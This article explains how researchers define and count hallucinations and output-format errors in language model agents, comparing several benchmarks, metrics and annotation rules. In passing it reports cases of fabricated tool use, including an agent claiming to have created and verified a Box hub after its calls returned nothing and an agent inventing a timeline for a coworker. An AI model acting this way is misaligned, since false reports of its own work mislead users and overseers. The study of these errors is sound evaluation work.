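# Measuring hallucination and output-format errors in language model agents

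## What are hallucinations and format errors in a language model agent?

A language model agent is a language model that works in a loop, repeatedly choosing an action and receiving the result until it stops. People use agents to edit software, search the web and answer questions that take several lookups. Evaluators often count two kinds of agent error. A hallucination is content or an action that nothing supports, such as a report on a file the agent never opened. A format error is output that breaks a required format, so the surrounding software cannot use it. Evaluators usually publish both counts as rates, which depend heavily on what they accepted as support and how they counted errors.

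### One run, step by step

The harness is the software that builds the model's prompt, reads the model's output, runs the tools the model requests and returns the results. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the harness in Codex, OpenAI's software agent. The harness sends the model the user's request and a list of tools. Each tool has a schema, a machine-readable description of the fields it accepts. For example, Codex's shell tool runs commands on the user's computer. Its schema has fields for the command, the working directory and a time limit, and only the command is required. The model then produces either a final message or a tool call, which is a structured request with a tool name and arguments. After a tool call, the harness appends the tool's output to the prompt and queries the model again.

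In Bolin's example, a user wants an architecture diagram in a project's README file. The model writes a short thought about what it needs, then requests a shell command that prints the file. The harness returns the text as the observation. The model can make more calls, and at least one has to write to the file. The run ends with a message telling the user that the diagram is in place. The cycle of thought, action and observation goes back to *ReAct*, in which Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) prompted a model to alternate written reasoning with actions. The full record of a run is called its trajectory.

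A model can hallucinate at almost any step. In a thought, it may claim that the README already has an architecture section before it has seen the file. In a tool call, it may name a file that does not exist and that nobody mentioned. The harness supplies the observation, but the model can misreport it in the next thought. In the final message, the model may say it has finished a diagram although no command that writes to the file succeeded. This is fabricated tool use, which means reporting a result or a completed action when no call that would produce it succeeded.

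Format errors occur where software has to parse the model's output. The arguments of a call may be invalid JSON (a common text format for structured data), or they may leave out the required command. At the end of the run, the model may write a paragraph where an evaluator's script needs a single number. Whether an output counts as a format error can depend on how strictly it is checked. For example, the tool definition in Bolin's post requires the command as an array (a list of separate pieces), while the sample call supplies it as one string. This is probably just a simplification, but a checker that applied the printed schema strictly would log a format error, and a lenient harness would run the command. A call to a tool that is not on the agent's list is arguably both a format error and a hallucination.

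Agents differ from chatbots in that an error in the middle of a run can affect later steps. The survey *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (Lin, Ning and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent's run formally as a loop. At step t, the agent holds a belief b_t about its surroundings. It forms a plan from b_t and the goal, turns the plan into an action, and receives an observation. It then computes its next belief, b_{t+1}, from b_t, the action, the observation and its memory. Because b_{t+1} depends on b_t, a false belief affects later plans until an observation corrects it. Researchers disagree about which of the resulting behaviours count as hallucinations.

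### Where the word came from

Evaluators of agents took their sense of "hallucination" largely from work on automatic summaries. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, counted a summary as hallucinated if it contained any span of words that the source article did not support. They called the error intrinsic when the summary misrepresented material from the article, and extrinsic when it added something the article did not contain. For example, one source article reported that Zac Goldsmith had won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London and that Labour's Sadiq Khan was his likely rival. A system that wrote "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan" made an intrinsic error, and one that wrote "Nigel Goldsmith" made an extrinsic error. Another system added that the election was in 2016, which is true but still an extrinsic hallucination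 because the article does not mention the date.

Researchers separate faithfulness from factual correctness. A claim is faithful if a given source supports it, and factually correct if it is true of the world. Maynez and colleagues had annotators check summaries of 500 BBC articles, written by four systems and by the BBC's own journalists, for hallucinations, meaning content the article did not support. They found hallucinations in 73% to 79% of the machine summaries, depending on the system, and in 76.9% of the journalists' summaries. Treating these figures as error rates would rank the journalists behind the best system, even though journalists can add true information that their articles leave out. More than 90% of the best system's hallucinations, however, were false. The systems are obsolete and the percentages don't describe current models, but the definition still counts a true claim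 as a hallucination if the source doesn't support it.

The definition of "intrinsic" has also drifted. *Challenges in Domain-Specific Abstractive Summarization and How to Overcome them* (2023) gives the definitions now in common use, in which an intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source and an extrinsic one cannot be verified from it. If a document mentions an earthquake in 2020, dating it to 2015 is intrinsic, and adding a flood it never mentions is extrinsic. In *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)*, Müller, Steiger and colleagues (2026) instead describe intrinsic hallucinations as arising from internal inconsistency. The same phrase can therefore get different labels under different definitions. Maynez and colleagues label the description of Khan as a former mayor intrinsic, but note only that the article does not confirm it. An annotator who required a contradiction might well label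 it extrinsic.

An agent's sources are the user's request, its instructions and a growing set of tool results, rather than a single document. Contradiction is still fairly easy to test for, since an evaluator can compare a claim with the tool result it misreports. It is harder to test for hallucination by checking whether a claim is missing from the sources. An agent that writes code relies constantly on programming knowledge that no tool result contains, and an evaluator who flagged all of it would count correct statements as hallucinations, as happened with the BBC journalists' summaries.

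### Objections to the word

Hicks, Humphries and Slater reject the hallucination metaphor altogether. In *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024), they argue that language models are indifferent to the truth of their outputs, which makes those outputs bullshit in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense. They distinguish soft bullshit, which requires only a lack of concern for truth, from hard bullshit, which requires an attempt to mislead the audience about what the speaker is trying to do, and say the models produce at least the soft kind. In Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, they add that this applies even when the output is true, and that talk of hallucination can shift blame away from a program's makers and users.

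This philosophical argument doesn't give an evaluator a useful measure. If every output has the property, the rate is always 100%, and someone still has to separate the supported claims from the unsupported ones. The argument also rests partly on the observation that nothing in a chatbot's text generation checks whether the text is true, which is less clearly true of an agent that opens a file before reporting on it.

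Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, prefer the term "confabulation" to "hallucination". They point out that in psychiatry a hallucination is a sensory experience without an external stimulus, and language models have no sensory experience. Confabulation means producing incorrect details without recognising that they are incorrect. The US standards agency NIST adopted the term in its 2024 profile of generative AI risks. Its definition covers confidently stated false content, as well as output that diverges from the prompt or contradicts earlier statements in the same context.

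Researchers also disagree about what the newer term, confabulation, means. Farquhar and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, reserve it for claims that are wrong and arbitrary, in that the answer changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, when asked the same question about the target of the drug sotorasib, a model sometimes gives the right protein variant and sometimes a wrong one. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, use the word for nearly the opposite case. They rephrase a question and vary the instructions and sampling settings, and they call an error a confabulation only if the model stays confidently wrong throughout. If the model gets the right answer under any of these variations, they call the error a semantic illusion. A wrong answer about sotorasib would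 presumably count as one.

Kim and colleagues also audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title, published at five major venues between 2021 and 2025. Only 35% defined a hallucination as a confident or plausible error. In a small survey, 23 of 24 first authors thought researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only 4 reported having done so in their own work. Kim and colleagues still use "hallucination" as the umbrella term, which seems harmless as long as the evaluator names the standard of support.

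### From a concept to a number

To turn the concept into a rate, an evaluator has to choose a definition, a unit (a claim, a step, a tool call or a whole run), a rule for labelling each unit, a grader to apply the rule, and a denominator. Maynez and colleagues made these choices for summaries, and Yao and colleagues made them for an early agent when they read trajectories and sorted the failures by hand.

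| Decision | Maynez and colleagues | Yao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Words that the article does not support | "Hallucinated reasoning trace or facts" |
| Unit | One summary | One trajectory |
| Labelling rule | At least one word that all three annotators marked | One main cause for each failure |
| Grader | Trained annotators | Human readers |
| Denominator | 500 summaries per source | Sampled failures of each method |

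The labelling rule can change the measured hallucination rate. Maynez and colleagues counted a word as hallucinated only if all three annotators marked it. If one annotator had been enough, their rates would have been the same or higher. Yao and colleagues classed endless repetition of the same step as a reasoning error. But elsewhere in the same paper, they describe an agent in a text-based household game that kept acting as though a sink held a pepper shaker, and they call the repeated moves hallucinating actions.

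They used PaLM-540B, a 2022 model, on HotpotQA, a set of questions that each need facts from two or more Wikipedia passages. They compared an agent that could search Wikipedia with the same model reasoning from memory, and sampled 50 correct and 50 incorrect trajectories from each. Hallucination accounted for 56% of the failures from memory and 0% of the agent's failures. These percentages cover only failed runs, and 6% of the agent's correct answers also rested on hallucinated reasoning or facts.

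The same errors can produce very different rates depending on the denominator. Suppose an agent completes 100 runs of 20 steps each, and graders find 40 hallucinated steps spread over 25 runs. The rate is 2% per step and 25% per run. If only 400 of the 2,000 steps contain a checkable claim, and all 40 errors are among them, the rate is 10% per checkable step. The per-run rate also depends on run length. If each step independently had a 2% chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%, in a run of 20 steps, and about 64% in a run of 50. An agent that takes on longer tasks can therefore have a higher per-run rate even if its per-step rate is the same.

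All of these rates are proxies for what usually matters, which is whether the agent does useful work. Construct validity is the degree to which a score supports claims about what it is meant to measure. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed the construct validity of 445 language model benchmarks. About 78% defined the phenomenon they set out to measure, and nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% of the articles offered any evidence of construct validity. About a fifth of the benchmarks required structured output such as JSON, which can itself be hard for a model. On these benchmarks, a correct answer in the wrong format may score the same as a wrong answer. Bean and colleagues recommend testing format skills separately and allowing retries.

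Yao and colleagues' results suggest that hallucination rate is an imperfect proxy for accuracy. On HotpotQA, the searching agent hallucinated far less than the model working from memory, but it answered slightly fewer questions correctly (27.4% against 29.4%). On a fact-checking test, the agent did better, with 60.9% against 56.3%.

### Agreement and error statistics

When people do the grading, the usual check is to have two of them label the same material. Suppose two raters each mark 10 of 100 steps as hallucinated, and 6 of those steps are the same. They agree on these 6 and on the 86 steps that neither marked, so their raw agreement is 92%. But most steps are unmarked, and raters who picked 10 steps at random would agree often too. Both would mark a given step with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and both would pass over it with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which makes chance agreement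 82%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room the raters actually covered:

κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.56

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would give. The lower figure reflects the raters' agreement on marked steps better than 92% does, since they agreed on only 6 of the 14 steps that either of them marked. Kappa also depends on how common the label is. If each rater had marked 50 steps and they had still disagreed on 8, raw agreement would again be 92%, but kappa would be 0.84.

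Careful raters can still produce moderate kappa values. When pairs of Bean and colleagues' expert reviewers coded the same 46 papers, they reached an average of 0.524 on a related statistic, the Brennan–Prediger kappa, which calculates chance agreement from the number of available answers. Two raters can also make the same mistake, so a high kappa does not prove that their labels are right.

Evaluators often treat one set of labels as the reference and score a detector against it. The detector may be an LLM judge, which is a language model prompted to grade another model's output. A false positive is a step that the detector flags but that isn't marked in the reference, and a false negative is a marked step that the detector misses. Precision (P) is the share of flagged steps that are marked in the reference, and recall (R) is the share of marked steps that the detector flags. F1 is their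 harmonic mean, 2PR / (P + R), which is high only when both are high.

If we treat the second rater above as the detector, its precision, recall and F1 are all 0.6. A detector that flags 20 steps, including 9 of the 10 hallucinated steps in the reference, has a precision of 0.45 and a recall of 0.9, but its F1 is also 0.6. On the same steps, the first detector would give a hallucination rate of 10% and the second a rate of 20%.

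A hallucination rate is subjective in the weak sense that it depends on choices that competent people make differently. It is not arbitrary, because another team can adopt the same definition, unit and labelling rule, grade the same trajectories, and see how close it comes to the published figure. Müller and colleagues' scale is subjective in a stronger sense. It measures how reliable a model's output seemed to the user, with ten questionnaire items, and the 193 participants in their study rated responses whose truth nobody had established.

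## Which agent behaviours do researchers count as hallucinations?

Most people would call it a hallucination if an agent reported a result that no tool had returned. It is less clear whether a lucky guess, a mistake the agent soon corrects, a skipped step or a plain wrong answer counts as one. Five recent papers give rules explicit enough to apply to the same run, and they often lead to different verdicts. The rules differ mainly in what a grader compares the agent's behaviour with: a reference answer, the agent's own context, a prescribed workflow, the user's words or the computer the agent is working on.

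### Wrong final answers

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHallu*, judge a whole run by its answer. They write a trajectory as τ, its final result as y(τ) and the reference answer as y*. A run counts as hallucinated if

y(τ) ≠ y*

Some researchers apply the term "hallucination" only to runs that end in a coherent, plausible answer. An agent that runs out of turns has failed, but under this rule it hasn't hallucinated.

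To find the step at fault, they ask what would have happened if the agent had got that step right. Replace step t with a correct version, let the agent carry on from there, and call the new trajectory τ⁽ᵗ⁾. The set of hallucinated steps is then

H(τ) = { t : y(τ) ≠ y* and y(τ⁽ᵗ⁾) = y* }

and the step to blame is the earliest one in the set. In their opening example, an agent matches the labels X, Y and Z to the wrong regions in its first step, passes them to a Python tool and gets a wrong answer. The tool call contains the wrong values too, but the blame falls on the first step.

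This formula is hard to apply as written. An agent might reach the right answer from a corrected step on one attempt and miss it on the next, and the formula doesn't specify how many attempts must succeed. The annotation procedure Liu and colleagues describe includes no re-runs. Their annotators read each trajectory alongside a model-written solution and traced the error back to its root, so the labels are human judgements about what a correction would have done.

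The standard here is factual correctness, so the rule covers errors that have little to do with invented content, such as arithmetic mistakes. Errors that begin with the user also count. Of the 443 hallucinated runs, 73 belong to a "human-interaction" type, which covers incorrect messages from the user, so an agent can be counted as hallucinating even when it faithfully relied on what it was told.

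The rule also makes hallucination and failure the same thing. Suppose an agent gives a plausible answer in 80 of 100 runs, and 60 of those answers are right. Its hallucination rate is 20/80, or 25%, and its accuracy on those 80 runs is 75%. The two rates always add up to 100%, so researchers can't use this definition to test whether agents that hallucinate less also succeed more.

### Unfaithful actions and steps

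Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *MIRAGE-Bench*, judge single actions instead. They count an action as a hallucination if it is unfaithful to the agent's instructions, its earlier actions and their results, or its latest observation. In one of their cases, an agent has to message two colleagues about invalid passwords. It writes to Mike Chen and then tries to open a chat with Mark Johnson, but the click fails and the screen still shows the chat with Mike. The agent assumes the switch worked and sends Mike the message meant for Mark.

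Zhang and colleagues treat hallucinated actions as a subset of wrong actions. They don't count errors that occur because the agent doesn't know the software, plans badly or has lost part of the history from its context window. A grader therefore has to work out why the agent went wrong. An agent that clicks the wrong button may have misread the page or may never have known what the button does. The main evidence is the agent's written thought, which may be short or misleading.

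Badave, Borse and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Final Answers*, use a broader rule. Their dataset, Trajel, contains runs in which several agents with different roles share an industrial maintenance task. For step t, E_t is the set of earlier observations, K is the task specification and role(a_t) is the remit of the agent that acts. A thought or action g_t is a hallucination if

g_t ⊭ E_t or g_t ⊭ K or g_t ⊭ role(a_t)

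where ⊭ means "is not consistent with". They define consistency strictly, so that the source has to contain or imply every entity, value and claim in the step. Taken literally, this would flag the first step of practically every run, because there are no earlier observations and E₁ is empty. They presumably mean the three sources to work together, and their reviewers can't have applied the formula word for word.

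They divide hallucinations into five types:

- **Factual:** the step contradicts the data.
- **Referential:** it refers to something that never appeared in the run.
- **Logical:** its conclusion doesn't follow from its premises.
- **Procedural:** it skips, reorders or makes up a required step.
- **Scope:** the agent acts outside its role.

A step can involve more than one type of hallucination. In one run, a user asked whether the water flow in a chiller showed anomalies. The anomaly detection tool returned nothing, but the agent that wrote the summary reported that it had found anomalies. Badave and colleagues label this hallucination both factual and procedural.

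Procedural violations account for 38.5% of the hallucinations in the dataset, so a researcher who regarded skipped steps as ordinary mistakes would count many fewer hallucinations. It is less clear what belongs in the scope type, because the formal definition concerns an agent's role, while the prompt for the LLM judge describes scope hallucinations as answering a different question or changing the target of the task.

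The instructions for human reviewers define hallucination more narrowly than the formula does. Under these instructions, reviewers should not treat failure as a hallucination without clear evidence of fabrication, or count repetition or self-correction on its own. Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, list redoing completed steps as unfaithful to the history. If an agent runs the same successful search twice for no reason, the two teams would probably label the repeat differently.

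### Correct guesses

Vijayvargiya and Lokesh (2026), in *Actionable Hallucination Detection*, look only at the arguments of tool calls. They count an argument as a hallucination if the user never provided it, explicitly or implicitly, even if the value is correct.

They produce most of their labels automatically, using a simulated user with a hidden goal. In their example, the user wants to fly from Melbourne to Sydney on 26 March 2027. The simulator records a 1 for each detail the user has revealed and a 0 for each detail withheld. After the message "I want to fly to Sydney", the destination has a 1, while the origin and the date have a 0. If the agent then books a flight from Melbourne, the origin is a hallucination, even though it matches the user's goal. If the agent had asked first and the user had answered "Melbourne", the same argument would not be a hallucination.

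Researchers don't count several other errors as hallucinations. They give calling the wrong tool its own label, and they treat missing arguments and syntax errors as limits on the model's capability, so an agent that writes "tomorrow" where the tool requires a date in digits has not hallucinated.

This conflicts with the claim that hallucinated actions are a subset of wrong actions. Zhang and colleagues describe a wrong action as incorrect or suboptimal behaviour that leads to an unwanted or failed outcome. The Melbourne booking gives the user the outcome they wanted, so it can't be a hallucination on their account, even though it is one on the other account.

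The two are closer in practice than in theory. In another case from Zhang and colleagues, an agent asks a coworker to approve taking some code repositories offline, and the coworker asks how long this will last. The agent says one to two weeks, which nothing in its context supports. The grading rules for such cases give the lowest score to an agent that makes up an answer, and the grader doesn't have to find out how long the work really took. Zhang and colleagues could keep the subset claim by treating every unsupported guess as suboptimal, since the agent could have asked. But "wrong" would then include actions that did no harm.

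People can also disagree about what "implicitly" covers. Someone who asks for an email about a topic has arguably left the subject line and body to the agent. The detector that Vijayvargiya and Lokesh trained flags a made-up subject and body, though they acknowledge that a human judge might accept both. Their rule works best when the user supplies most details, as with a flight booking. A coding agent gets most of its file paths from directory listings, so a grader who checked only the user's messages would flag nearly all of them.

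### False assumptions about the environment

Shan, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *StateMirror*, set the conversation aside and check each call of a coding agent against the computer it runs on. Let s be the state of the workspace just before a call a, including its files, installed packages and current directory. Let φ(a) be the set of conditions that the call assumes, and let ψ(p, s) test whether condition p is true in state s. The violated conditions are

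H(a, s) = { p ∈ φ(a) : ψ(p, s) = false }

and the call is a hallucination if this set isn't empty. A command to run the script reproduce.py assumes that the script exists. A line of Python that imports DVC from the package dvc assumes that the package defines that name. In another of their examples, an agent wants to search lines 100 to 1200 of a file, but the tool takes the first number as a file name, and no file called "100" exists.

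The label doesn't depend on whether the agent finished its task, or on whether the information it had supported the call. If the user gives the agent an outdated path, a call that uses it has a false precondition and counts as a hallucination. If the agent invents a path that happens to exist, the call doesn't count as one. Vijayvargiya and Lokesh would presumably label both cases the opposite way.

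Programmers sometimes run a command to find out whether it works, such as importing a package to see whether it is installed. The definition covers only conditions that the call assumes are true, so a deliberate test arguably shouldn't count. But the command looks the same whether the agent is testing a condition or assuming it, so a grader would again have to infer the agent's purpose.

### Wrong tools and other errors

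Choosing the wrong tool is another disputed case. Qi, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, count it as a hallucination whether the tool is unavailable or merely incorrect for the request. If the agent picks the right tool, they then count made-up argument names, schema violations and incorrect values. Their overall rate combines the two stages:

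overall rate = S + (1 − S) × U

Here S is the share of requests where the model picks the wrong tool, and U is the share of the remaining calls that have a faulty argument. If S is 20% and U is 25%, the overall rate is 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.25, or 40%.

Several other definitions would exclude much of that 40%. Vijayvargiya and Lokesh put wrong tool choices in a separate class. Zhang and colleagues exclude wrong choices that come from unfamiliarity with the software. Badave and colleagues, in the prompt for their LLM judge, list choosing an available but suboptimal tool as an example of what is not a hallucination.

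*Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) also uses "hallucination" narrowly. The researchers tested agents on replicas of office software such as Slack and the file-sharing service Box, and had an LLM judge label the errors in 4,032 runs. Hallucination is one of five causes of error in their scheme, alongside choosing the wrong endpoint (the address of a particular operation), parameter errors, execution errors and reasoning failures.

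One of their runs shows why the separation is useful. Claude Haiku 4.5 had to create a hub (a shared collection in Box) and add eight files to it. Without documentation, it tried a different Box feature and got back empty values. It then reported that it had created the hub, added the files and verified the result. Trying the wrong feature was a mistake about the software, but the false report, which is what would have misled the user, was fabricated tool use. Qi and colleagues' metric would record the first error but not the second, because it covers only tool calls.

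Lin and colleagues give the broadest definition in their survey, describing agent hallucinations as "fictitious or erroneous operations" driven by overconfident behaviour. These can occur in reasoning, execution, perception, memory or communication between agents. Unlike other errors, they write, hallucinations arise within the agent's own cognitive processes. This criterion is hard for a grader to check, and without it almost any confident mistake would qualify, so the survey is more useful for identifying where agents can go wrong than for deciding which errors to count as hallucinations.

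### One run under five rules

Suppose a user asks an agent for last week's average pressure in a pump. The agent's instructions require it to check the sensor's calibration record before it reports a figure. The user doesn't mention a unit, and the agent chooses bar, which happens to be the unit the user wants. It asks a tool to read /data/pump.csv in bar, but no such file exists and nobody had mentioned one. After the error message, the agent lists the directory, finds the right file and reads it. It never opens the calibration record, but its answer, 4.2 bar, is correct.

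| Rule | Guessed unit | Missing path | Skipped check | What the grader needs to know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | No | No | No | The reference answer |
| Zhang and colleagues | Unclear | Probably | Probably | Everything in the agent's context, and why it acted |
| Badave and colleagues | Yes, by the formula | Yes by the formula, perhaps not by the reviewers' instructions | Yes | Earlier observations, the required workflow and the agent's role |
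| Vijayvargiya and Lokesh | Yes | Yes | No | What the user had revealed, directly or by implication |
| Shan and colleagues | No | Yes | No | The state of the workspace just before each call |

Correctly applying different researchers' rules to the run gives anywhere from zero to three hallucinations. Under Liu and colleagues' rule there are none, because the answer is right. Under Shan and colleagues' rules there is one, the missing path, since "bar" is a valid value for the tool and a check that never happened has no preconditions to test. Badave and colleagues' formula covers all three events, although their reviewers might not count the missing path because the agent corrected itself.

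Small changes to the facts would change which behaviours count as hallucinations. If the user had written about pressures in bar earlier in the conversation, Vijayvargiya and Lokesh could treat the unit as implied. If the user had named the missing file, only Shan and colleagues would clearly still count the call as a hallucination. If the check had been good practice but not part of the instructions, Badave and colleagues would have no required step to compare the run with.

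Now suppose the calibration record shows that the sensor reads too high, so 4.2 bar is wrong. Liu and colleagues would count this run as hallucinated, even though the agent did exactly the same things as in the first version. They would blame the step at which the agent should have opened the record, because correcting the unit or the path would not have changed the answer.

### How the choice of cases shapes the rates

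A published hallucination rate also depends on which moments and which runs the researchers chose to grade. Zhang and colleagues looked for moments when hallucinations are likely. They identified six risk settings, including goals that can't be achieved, questions the agent has no information to answer, and actions that don't have the expected effect. They ran agents in six existing test environments and picked out steps where one of these risks was present and the context contained enough evidence for a correct decision. They saved the agent's complete input at each of these steps. A language model, o4-mini, wrote variations to enlarge the set.

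Each model under test receives a frozen input, called a snapshot, and produces only the next action. An LLM judge gives 2 points for a faithful action, 1 for an incomplete one and 0 for a hallucination. An incomplete action might be to keep searching for a field that doesn't exist, without either inventing it or reporting that the task is impossible. If C is the set of snapshots, the hallucination rate is

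HR = (number of snapshots in C with a score of 0) / |C|

This lets researchers test every model in the same situation and repeat the test without rebuilding a website or an office network. But the score can't show whether the agent would have noticed its mistake one step later.

Overall hallucination rates ranged from 25.7% for DeepSeek-reasoner to 44.2% for Llama 3.1 70B, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 29.0% and GPT-4o at 33.9%. DeepSeek-reasoner's evaluation was incomplete because some snapshots were too long for it. These models date from 2024 and the first half of 2025, so their rates are a poor guide to those of current models. Rates also differed widely between settings. GPT-4o hallucinated on 59.3% of the snapshots with unachievable goals and on none of those with pop-up distractions, so a different mix of settings would have produced a different overall rate.

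A rate at risky moments isn't an estimate of how often agents hallucinate in ordinary use. If R is a risky moment and H is a hallucination, the rate per step is

P(H) = P(R) × P(H | R) + P(not R) × P(H | not R)

The snapshots only help estimate P(H | R), the probability that the agent hallucinates at a risky step. To take invented figures, if the agent hallucinates on 34% of risky steps and 0.5% of the rest, its overall rate would be about 1.2% per step if 2% of steps in ordinary use are risky, and about 3.9% if 10% are. The benchmark wasn't designed to supply the real figures.

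Liu and colleagues selected whole runs, removing those that ended without an answer and those with only one or two valid steps. They also had four LLM judges label each run and name the step responsible, and dropped every run on which all four fully agreed. Of the 693 runs left, 443 (64%) count as hallucinated. That percentage reflects how they built the dataset, so it is not a hallucination rate for the agents, most of which ran on GPT-4o or GPT-4.1.

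The last filter also affects graders' scores. The best model in the main test, Gemini 2.5 Pro, named the right step in 41.1% of the hallucinated runs, against 8.7% for random guessing. It was also one of the four judges in the filter. The runs on which all four agreed were probably easier on average, so Gemini would likely have done better on an unfiltered set. GPT-5's score rose from 32.7% to 42.7% when the prompt showed it the trajectory one step at a time, but this used more than three times as many tokens. All of these graders date from 2025.

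Shan and colleagues started from ordinary runs, but they searched for candidate hallucinations among failed commands and error messages from the harness. They would have missed a false assumption that caused no error, such as when a script handled a missing file without raising one. They also kept at most one failed and one successful run for each software issue. This left 3,560 failed runs and 838 successful ones, so any rate that pools the two groups mostly reflects the failed runs.

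An agent's hallucination rate can change with its setup, even when the model and tasks stay the same. When Qi and colleagues replaced the correct tool with an equivalent one under another name, wrong selections by Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, rose from 22.7% to 50.4%. For four recent, stronger models, the rates rose from 3.9–8.6% to 19.6–31.4%. Pysklo and colleagues found that giving agents the relevant documentation reduced the share of runs with a hallucination by 21.2 percentage points. It seems more accurate to attribute these rates to a model with a particular set of tools and instructions than to the model alone.

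### The case for several definitions

A single definition would make papers easier to compare, but the people who use these counts want to know different things. Someone repairing an agent wants to find the step that made the answer wrong, and the rule from Liu and colleagues is designed to identify it. That rule can't provide a warning during a run because it requires the reference answer.

Someone deciding whether to let an agent book flights or delete files needs to know how often it acts on details that nobody gave it. It is sensible to count correct guesses as well as wrong ones, because an agent that guesses will sooner or later make a wrong booking for a user with different plans. The operator of an industrial plant may have similar reasons to count a skipped check even when the final reading is correct.

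Shan and colleagues traced what happened after agents made calls with false preconditions. Agents that recovered took a median of 3 steps and 22,400 tokens to do so, and in 30.3% of the traced cases the agent never successfully retried the command. The extra computing costs money, which is a reason to count these calls even if the agent eventually completes the task.

Some evidence suggests that these behaviours do not all have the same cause, which weakens the case for a single definition. If they shared a cause, a fix for one would tend to fix the others. Qi and colleagues tested five methods for reducing tool hallucinations on two small models. Wrong tool selections fell by an average of 8 percentage points with the tool definitions that the methods had been tuned on, but the rate of faulty arguments changed by no more than 1.5 points with any set of definitions. A single combined rate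 would have hidden this difference. However, this is only one study, and better methods might reduce both kinds of error.

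## How are format errors counted, and where do they turn into hallucinations?

Software can detect many format errors automatically, but the count depends on how strictly the harness reads the model's output, how many chances it gives the model to correct a mistake, and what the tool's schema allows. The schema can also determine whether an invented value is counted as a hallucination or a format error. If a model invents the name of a machine, a tool that accepts only listed names will reject the call as badly formed, while a tool that accepts any text will run it.

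### The checks a tool call goes through

*A Framework for Testing and Adapting REST APIs as LLM Tools* (Bandlamudi, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a request for a sorted list of records. The correct call sets per_page to the number 100, sort_by to "Priority" and sort_direction to "DESC" (descending). The model instead set per_page to the text "100", sort_by to "priority" with a lowercase p, and sort_direction to "DESC order".

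The harness first parses the call. This one is valid JSON, but if the model had left off the final brace, the harness could not have run any of the later checks. The harness then looks for the tool's name in its list of tools. Next, it checks against the schema that the required arguments are present, that every argument name is defined, and that each value has the right type. Here the string "100" fails because the value must be an integer.

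Whether "DESC order" fails depends on the schema. If the schema allows only "ASC" and "DESC", the software can reject the call. If the field accepts any text, the call reaches the tool, which may return an error, ignore the setting or sort the records the wrong way. Checking a call against the schema cannot reveal that the user wanted 10 records rather than 100. At the end of the run, an evaluator's script may also check the final answer's layout.

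Some of these errors are trivial. In another example from Bandlamudi and colleagues, a user asks for a support ticket with status 302, and the model sends the number 302 when the tool requires the text "302". They also count a value error when the user writes "john doe" and the model passes "John Doe".

Researchers disagree about which failures are format errors. AgentBench, a 2023 benchmark with eight environments, separated replies in an invalid format from invalid actions, which followed the format but weren't valid choices. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a review of 27 papers, lists the seven error types in ToolScan, from 2024. Only one is invalid formatting. The others are wrong argument names, wrong argument types, wrong argument values, invented function names, too few calls and repeated calls.

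Bandlamudi and colleagues group wrong names, types and values as input specification errors, but they describe a model that invents an argument name as hallucinating. They define another class, malformed output, as a failure to interpret what a tool returned, but their example is an error from the agent software when it could not parse the model's own text.

*WideSearch* (Wong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests agents that search the web and fill in large tables. It uses "tool invocation error" for badly formed arguments, missing arguments and calls to tools that don't exist, and "output formatting error" for a missing or malformed final table. ToolScan instead gives calls to nonexistent tools their own error type. Qi and colleagues count schema violations as hallucinations, while Vijayvargiya and Lokesh exclude missing arguments and syntax errors. Totals for "format errors" are therefore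 hard to compare across papers unless researchers also report how many calls failed each check.

### Parsers, retries and denominators

Roig (2025), in *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?*, read 900 trajectories from three models by hand. In one of the easiest tasks, the agent had to create two blank files in a directory that did not exist. Granite 4 Small, an IBM model with 32 billion parameters, succeeded in 29 of 30 runs. In the remaining run, it omitted the final closing brace from its first tool call. The harness returned a message saying that no valid tool call had been found and requesting better-formatted JSON. The model tried 19 more times. It repeated the call, made unnecessary changes to character escaping, and eventually switched to a different tool, but it never added the brace. The run ended at the harness's limit of 20 rounds.

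This one missing brace can produce very different error rates, depending on how errors are counted. Suppose each of the 29 successful runs made three correct calls, one for the directory and one for each file.

| What the evaluator counts | Rate |
|---|---|
| Malformed calls, out of all calls | 20 of 107 (18.7%) |
| Malformed calls, leaving out retries | 1 of 88 (1.1%) |
| Runs with at least one malformed call | 1 of 30 (3.3%) |
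| Calls that still fail after automatic repair | 0 of 90 (0%) |

A harness that added the missing brace would probably have kept the run from failing. That repair is fairly safe because the call has only one sensible completion. It would be riskier if the model's output had broken off in the middle of a file's contents, since closing the brackets would produce a valid call that writes an incomplete file. Evaluators who allow repairs can still log the original output, so that they don't credit the model with valid calls that the repair tool produced.

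In another task, the agent had to copy two lines from a long text file. Granite failed in 6 of 30 runs (20%), each time because it did not recover from a tool-call error. It recovered from such errors in 2 other runs, so they affected 27% of runs in total. Some of the errors occurred because this harness accepts only one tool call per round and rejects any output with two. A harness that allowed several calls at once would have run those calls.

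A call can also parse correctly and still contain broken code. In a data analysis task, Granite put too many backslashes before the line breaks in its Python code. The JSON was valid, so the harness accepted the call, and the error appeared only when Python tried to run the code. An evaluator who counts only parser errors, and not failed executions, would miss this failure.

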